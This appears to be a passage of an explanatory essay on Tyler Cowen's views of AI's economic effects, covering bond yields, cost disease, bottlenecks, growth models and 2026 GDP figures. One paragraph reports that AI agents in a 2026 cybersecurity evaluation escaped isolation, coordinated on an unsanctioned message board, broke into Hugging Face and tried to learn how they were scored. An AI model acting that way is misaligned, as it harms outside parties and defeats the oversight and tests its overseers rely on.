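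Evidence from actual bond prices is also hard to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. On the simple theory, investors responded to impressive new models by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But the gains from AI might instead be going to rich people who save a lot, or investors might think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but cannot say which explanation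 is right.

Real rates have risen a good deal in 2026. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the American 30-year rate at 2.75% on 31 March, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The 10-year rate was 2.36% in mid-July, up from 2.06% a year earlier, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). By August, real rates across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, according to Robertson's Reuters article *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). They probably rose again in November, when inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.9%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026).

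With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a real rate of 2.75% still implies ordinary growth of 1.75% a year. Halperin thought investors were nowhere near expecting what many people in San Francisco expect.

AI may also be raising interest rates because companies are borrowing so much to build data centres. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by five large technology companies. Real yields on 10-year government bonds rose by about 0.03 percentage points more on the days these issues were announced than on other days. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Neither explanation requires investors to expect AI to bring utopia or extinction.

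Cowen might not be surprised by the muddle. When Patel asked him why interest rates had been falling for centuries, he quoted what he calls Cowen's third law: "All propositions about real interest rates are wrong."

### Waiting for a headline incident

Patel also asked how Washington would react as AI companies trained ever larger models. Cowen expected it to do little until there was an "SBF-like incident", and then to overreact. He was referring to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Cowen said the incident need not be important, as long as it made headlines. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who expects an overreaction should want sensible rules beforehand.

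A plausible candidate came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

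The first half of Cowen's forecast has held up fairly well. In October 2023, before the interview, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress was still considering rival AI bills in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

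The overreaction has not come, at least from the federal government. Two months after the breach, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He set up an AI task force in October but told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). California went further, but suing over an actual break-in is hardly an overreaction. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

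Five months is a short time, and Cowen set no deadline. He also did not say how big the headlines would have to be, so he could argue that the real incident is still to come.

### Cowen's statements since 2024

Cowen has changed his mind more about what AI can do than about whether it will destroy the world. In January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, he gave Baskin an interview, *Progress Studies*, for the magazine *The Point*. Stanford's Book Haven blog quotes him as saying that he had never found the scenario of AI destroying the world convincing. He said that AI could not interact with the physical world in the necessary way, and that "It doesn't think. It's a predictive language model."

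In 2025 Cowen told the cardiologist Eric Topol that he had already seen AGI, saying "I know it when I see it." He can no longer dismiss the danger on the grounds that AI doesn't think. His 2024 argument to Patel does not depend on that claim, since competition between states would be just as hard to stop if AI were highly capable.

He has also become more hopeful about American influence. According to a summary by TBPN Digest, he argued in April 2025 that China's leading models were built on American ones and so contained Western ways of reasoning, which he saw as a form of soft power. If he is right, America has an advantage, but losing the race would also be less frightening than he suggested in 2023, when he warned of a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

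In January 2026, Cowen wanted the Federal Reserve to concentrate on a more conventional danger, the risk that AI poses to the financial system, and to avoid side issues such as green energy, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen on Kevin Warsh, precious metals as meme stocks* (2026). A central bank can work on that risk without an international agreement.

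## The 2025 interview: why Cowen expects AI to raise growth slowly

In their fourth interview, Cowen and Patel argued about explosive growth rather than catastrophe. Explosive growth means the whole economy growing by about 20% a year or more, compared with about 2% in rich countries today. In early 2024, Cowen had already told Patel that 10% growth for decades was implausible. At the Progress Conference that autumn, he estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He explained his reasons the following February in a Marginal Revolution post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025).

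### Cost disease

Cowen began with cost disease, an idea from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. When some industries become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and slower industries must match those wages or lose workers. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, but each now expects a modern income. Slow sectors therefore become more expensive and take a growing share of spending.

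Cowen told Patel that much of the American economy is slow in this sense. He guessed that government consumption was 18% of the economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. With an unknown amount for nonprofits, he put the total at half. He thought competitors would take perhaps 30 years to replace the organisations that fail to use AI.

Cowen's categories overlap, since government consumption already includes public schools, and many hospitals and private universities are nonprofits. Without the double counting, the total is probably closer to 40%. He has since given a range of 40% to 50% in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a podcast interview with the founder of an AI company.

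A forecast as low as Cowen's requires more than a large slow sector. If half the economy kept growing at 2% and AI raised the other half's growth to 20%, the whole economy would grow by 11% in the first year. The fast half's share of total spending must also fall as its output grows, which happens if people cannot easily use its products in place of the slow half's.

Take two sectors, A and B, that start at 1 and are equally important, with fixed amounts of labour and capital in each. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people replace one sector's output with the other's. If it is 0.5, which is low, total output is:

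Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If AI raises A tenfold and leaves B alone, output rises only to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82. Output can't exceed 2, however much A increases. A's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, because its price drops faster than people buy more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same logic to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can limit growth.

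The example also allows much faster growth than Cowen expects, at least for a while. If A grows by 20% a year, output grows by 9% in the first year. Growth slows to about 1.5% by the time A has risen tenfold, nearly 13 years later, but averages almost 5% over that period. Cost disease can rule out lasting explosive growth, but to justify his estimate of half a percentage point, Cowen also has to show that AI will improve even the fast sectors slowly.

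The ceiling disappears if the sectors substitute for each other easily. With an elasticity of 2, a tenfold rise in A lifts output to 4.33, and with perfect substitutes it lifts output to 5.5. Software can replace some services more easily than others. An AI tutor might replace many lectures, for example, but software cannot replace a hip operation.

Patel questioned the assumption that B stays constant. He said that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times as many. In the example, also doubling B raises output to 3.33, and raising B tenfold raises output to 10. Cowen replied that labour is only one of several inputs, and that a large increase in intelligence makes all the others limit output more.

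Whether Patel's objection holds depends on what B is short of. It holds for a barbershop once robots can cut hair, because a barbershop is short of barbers. A drug company waiting for the results of a clinical trial would gain little from a thousand more employees.

### Where the bottlenecks are

Cowen uses "bottleneck" to mean any scarce input that limits output, however plentiful the others are. When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen answered "Humans. Here they are," and greeted the audience. He expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes daily life, mostly from people who raised their children for a different world and do not want this one. He called that a "massive fight" and said he had no prediction about how it would go, which leaves a large uncertainty in his forecast of half a point.

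Energy is another constraint. Cowen welcomed recent interest in nuclear power but thought the new plants could take ten years or more and would supply only a small fraction of the energy Patel's vision required. Regulation is also a constraint. In his February post, Cowen gives the example of AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve the drugs, so new medicines would arrive only as fast as it approved them.

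He also thinks that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although it doesn't take a genius to work out how to supply it. Patel cited an argument by Cowen's co-blogger, Tabarrok, that very clever workers are extremely scarce. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has only about 164,000 across all its industries, and AI could multiply that number by a thousand. Cowen disagreed with Tabarrok, saying that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more and that great success takes a rare combination of eight or nine strengths.

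Wages are weak evidence for this if Cowen's own earlier guess is right. A year before, he told Patel that innovators capture perhaps only 2% to 5% of the value they create. A clever person's salary would then be a poor measure of what their ideas are worth to everyone else, and growth would come from those ideas.

The February post has a better argument, based on the O-ring model, which is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines the quality of the whole, as when a basketball team keeps attacking the opponents' worst defender. Cowen expects humans to become the weakest contributors wherever they work alongside AI, so making the AI smarter would add little.

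This holds only while a human is still involved in the process. Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, gave the example of call centres, where AI agents may soon do the whole job. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they were a small part of most economies. He thought humans would stay involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years.

### Diffusion and the experts

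Cowen thinks AI developers are "basically totally wrong" about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its invention into ordinary use. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but notes that new technologies have usually taken longer than even sophisticated observers expected. He says he sides with the experts in each field. He trusts AI researchers on how capable AI will become, and thinks most economists are "asleep" on that question, but he trusts the people who study diffusion on how fast it will spread.

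The rule is sensible if the two questions are separate, but they may not be. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors partly because people had to redesign the buildings around them. A sufficiently capable AI could do some of the redesigning itself. Cowen would presumably answer that somebody still has to let it. He told Hellermark how hard it is to ask a 40-year-old employee to relearn an entire job.

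He also notes in his post that North American growth has seldom strayed far from 2% a year, even through enormous technological change, and admits he cannot explain why. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes an example from the Stanford economist Chad Jones. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

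### China, the farmer and Chad Jones

Patel replied that someone in 2000 BC could have cited bottlenecks to dismiss the idea that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster, and would have been wrong. Cowen said that he and that person would have agreed it would take a long time. He added that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically only about 1.5% a year. That is a fair point about speed, but 1.5% was a huge acceleration by the standards of earlier millennia, so a long period of steady growth does not guarantee that the rate will stay the same.

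Patel cited China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took over. Cowen answered that China had started from about $200 per head and was still only a middle-income country. China could copy machines and methods that richer countries had developed, whereas a rich country using AI would have to invent new ones. Still, China's record counts against the view that construction, energy supply and bureaucracy cannot expand at 10% a year.

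They spent longest on Jones, who had spoken at the conference the day before. In his best-known model, growth comes from new ideas, researchers produce the ideas, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A simple version is:

g = cL / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of ideas, L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Patel argued that if AI multiplied the population of researchers by ten, the model would predict explosive growth. At first it does, since g rises tenfold, say from 2% to 20%, but g then falls as A grows. If β is 3, for example, the stock of ideas ends up about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Explosive growth lasts only if L keeps rising quickly, which could happen with AI because companies can spend their profits on more chips.

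Cowen rejected the model as too dependent on one factor. Renaissance Florence had about 60,000 people, he said, and its art still matters because so much went right among the best of them. He was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. Patel asked whether a world with a tenth of today's people could be as rich as ours. Cowen said no, because shrinking the population can destroy an economy even though expanding it does not help in proportion. His case against the model depends on this asymmetry, but the only evidence he offered for it was a comparison to companies that collapse when they shrink too much.

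He had also cited Jones a minute earlier as an expert who was not predicting very rapid growth. Jones's later work partly supports both men. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that only people can do. He expects these tasks to slow AI's effects considerably, but thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all of them. In June 2026 Jones went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the paper.

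### How much is half a point?

Cowen told Patel that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make an "enormous difference" over 30 or 40 years and would "transform the entire world". After 40 years, an economy growing 2% a year is 2.21 times its original size, while one growing 2.5% is 2.69 times its original size, or about 22% larger than the first. The slower economy would reach that level ten years later. Growth of 20% a year would double output in under four years and multiply it almost 1,500 times in 40.

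A gain of 22% is well worth having but hard to call a transformation. Cowen's best defence is that output figures miss much of what matters. If AI cures pancreatic cancer, he told Hellermark, the price of a cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and nobody knows how to put that into a growth rate. He may be right, but then his half-point forecast is about national accounts, and his claim of transformation needs other evidence.

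Cowen's example of a drug that arrives in 10 years instead of 20 fits his forecast well if AI simply brings every advance forward by ten years. An economy growing at 2% would then end up 22% larger, about the same gain as from an extra half point of annual growth for 40 years. But if each advance builds on the last and every step takes half as long, growth doubles to 4%.

After the interview appeared, Mowshowitz similarly complained that Cowen's own expectations for AI implied more growth than he forecast. Mowshowitz could make sense of the conversation only by assuming that AI would not get much better. In February Cowen wrote that none of his views rested on pessimism about what AI can do, so the two do disagree about the effects of very capable AI.

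Mowshowitz also accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done. He argued that people find new uses for intelligence when it becomes cheap, as they did for computing. He thought energy was a plausible bottleneck, but only after a good deal of growth.

This criticism is strongest against the precise number, which Cowen calls "very much a guess". His main support is that better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits broadband with about a full point of growth in the late 1990s. Cowen agrees that AI is far better than 1990s software, but says human adoption will hold the gain to about the same size. He doesn't explain why adoption should limit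 two such different technologies to the same degree.

### Forecasts since the interview

In March 2025 Cowen repeated his half-point forecast to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), and gave 5% growth as his upper bound. He called forecasts of 20% or 30% "absurd". He was still forecasting half a point in January 2026, according to TBPN Digest, and in a keynote summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Even with slow growth, he expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported, and thinks many well-paid professionals will hate the result.

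During the same period he decided that AGI had already arrived. He kept his growth forecast the same because he thinks people, rather than the quality of the models, limit growth. He told Hellermark that he would raise it immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, but thought this highly unlikely.

Patel grew more cautious about timing but kept his view of where AI would lead. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that AI systems could not learn on the job as an employee does, and he gave even odds that they would by 2032. He thought uptake was slow because it was hard to get ordinary human work out of the models, not because managers were stodgy, and he expected the models' value to jump once they could learn. Cowen blames people, rather than the technology, for the same modest results. If AI learns to do a whole job and growth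 barely changes, Cowen's explanation will look much better.

Other forecasts vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think AI capabilities are already exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They also list much higher forecasts, including those of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

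| Forecaster | Annual growth | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | 2.5% | Coming decades |
| Median of each group surveyed | 2.5% | By 2030 |
| Experts surveyed | About 4% | If AI progress is rapid |
| Clark | 3% to 5% | Ten years from 2025 |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | What AI could bring |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Possible in the decade ahead |

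Cowen's estimate is therefore quite typical of forecasts for the next few years. It looks low mainly when compared with forecasts by people who share his high opinion of AI.

### The economy in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is limited evidence of a trend, and *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate that growth will slow to 2.9%.

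Longer averages depend on where they start. Growth was 2.1% in the first quarter, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in August, and only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. It averaged about 2.2% over all four quarters, the same average Cowen quoted to Clark before adding anything for AI. Without the last quarter of 2025, the average is 2.9%, well above his forecast.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more direct test. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the full year it rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Both figures came out before the government revised third-quarter output upwards, so they may rise.

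Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds to output during construction, even if it later stands idle. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision partly to investment in AI and software. According to the podcast Capitalisn't, AI-related investment contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025.

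Explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two, and it has not begun. The half-point increase in annual growth that Cowen forecasts would be much harder to detect. If annual growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points, and the years are independent, it would take about 36 years of data for a half-point increase to reach twice its standard error. The figures so far fit Cowen's forecast, but they would also fit no effect or an increase of a full point.

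Adoption has been much faster than it was for electricity. In the Sana interview, Hellermark said that probably more than half of knowledge workers had started using AI within two or three years, and asked Cowen why growth did not reflect it. Cowen replied that growth figures from the early age of electricity are highly imperfect, and that growth rates are bad at capturing things nobody could do before. At the start of the conversation, he had given another reason, which was that people often use AI to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and take the saved time as leisure, which does not count as output.

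Cowen expects the larger gains to come from faster science, which he thinks could take ten years or more in many areas. He doubts that simulations will test most scientific ideas in the next 20 or 30 years, so people will have to run experiments, and he expects the economy to train millions of them to do it. The faster that happens, the less reason there is to limit the estimate of AI's boost to annual growth to half a percentage point.
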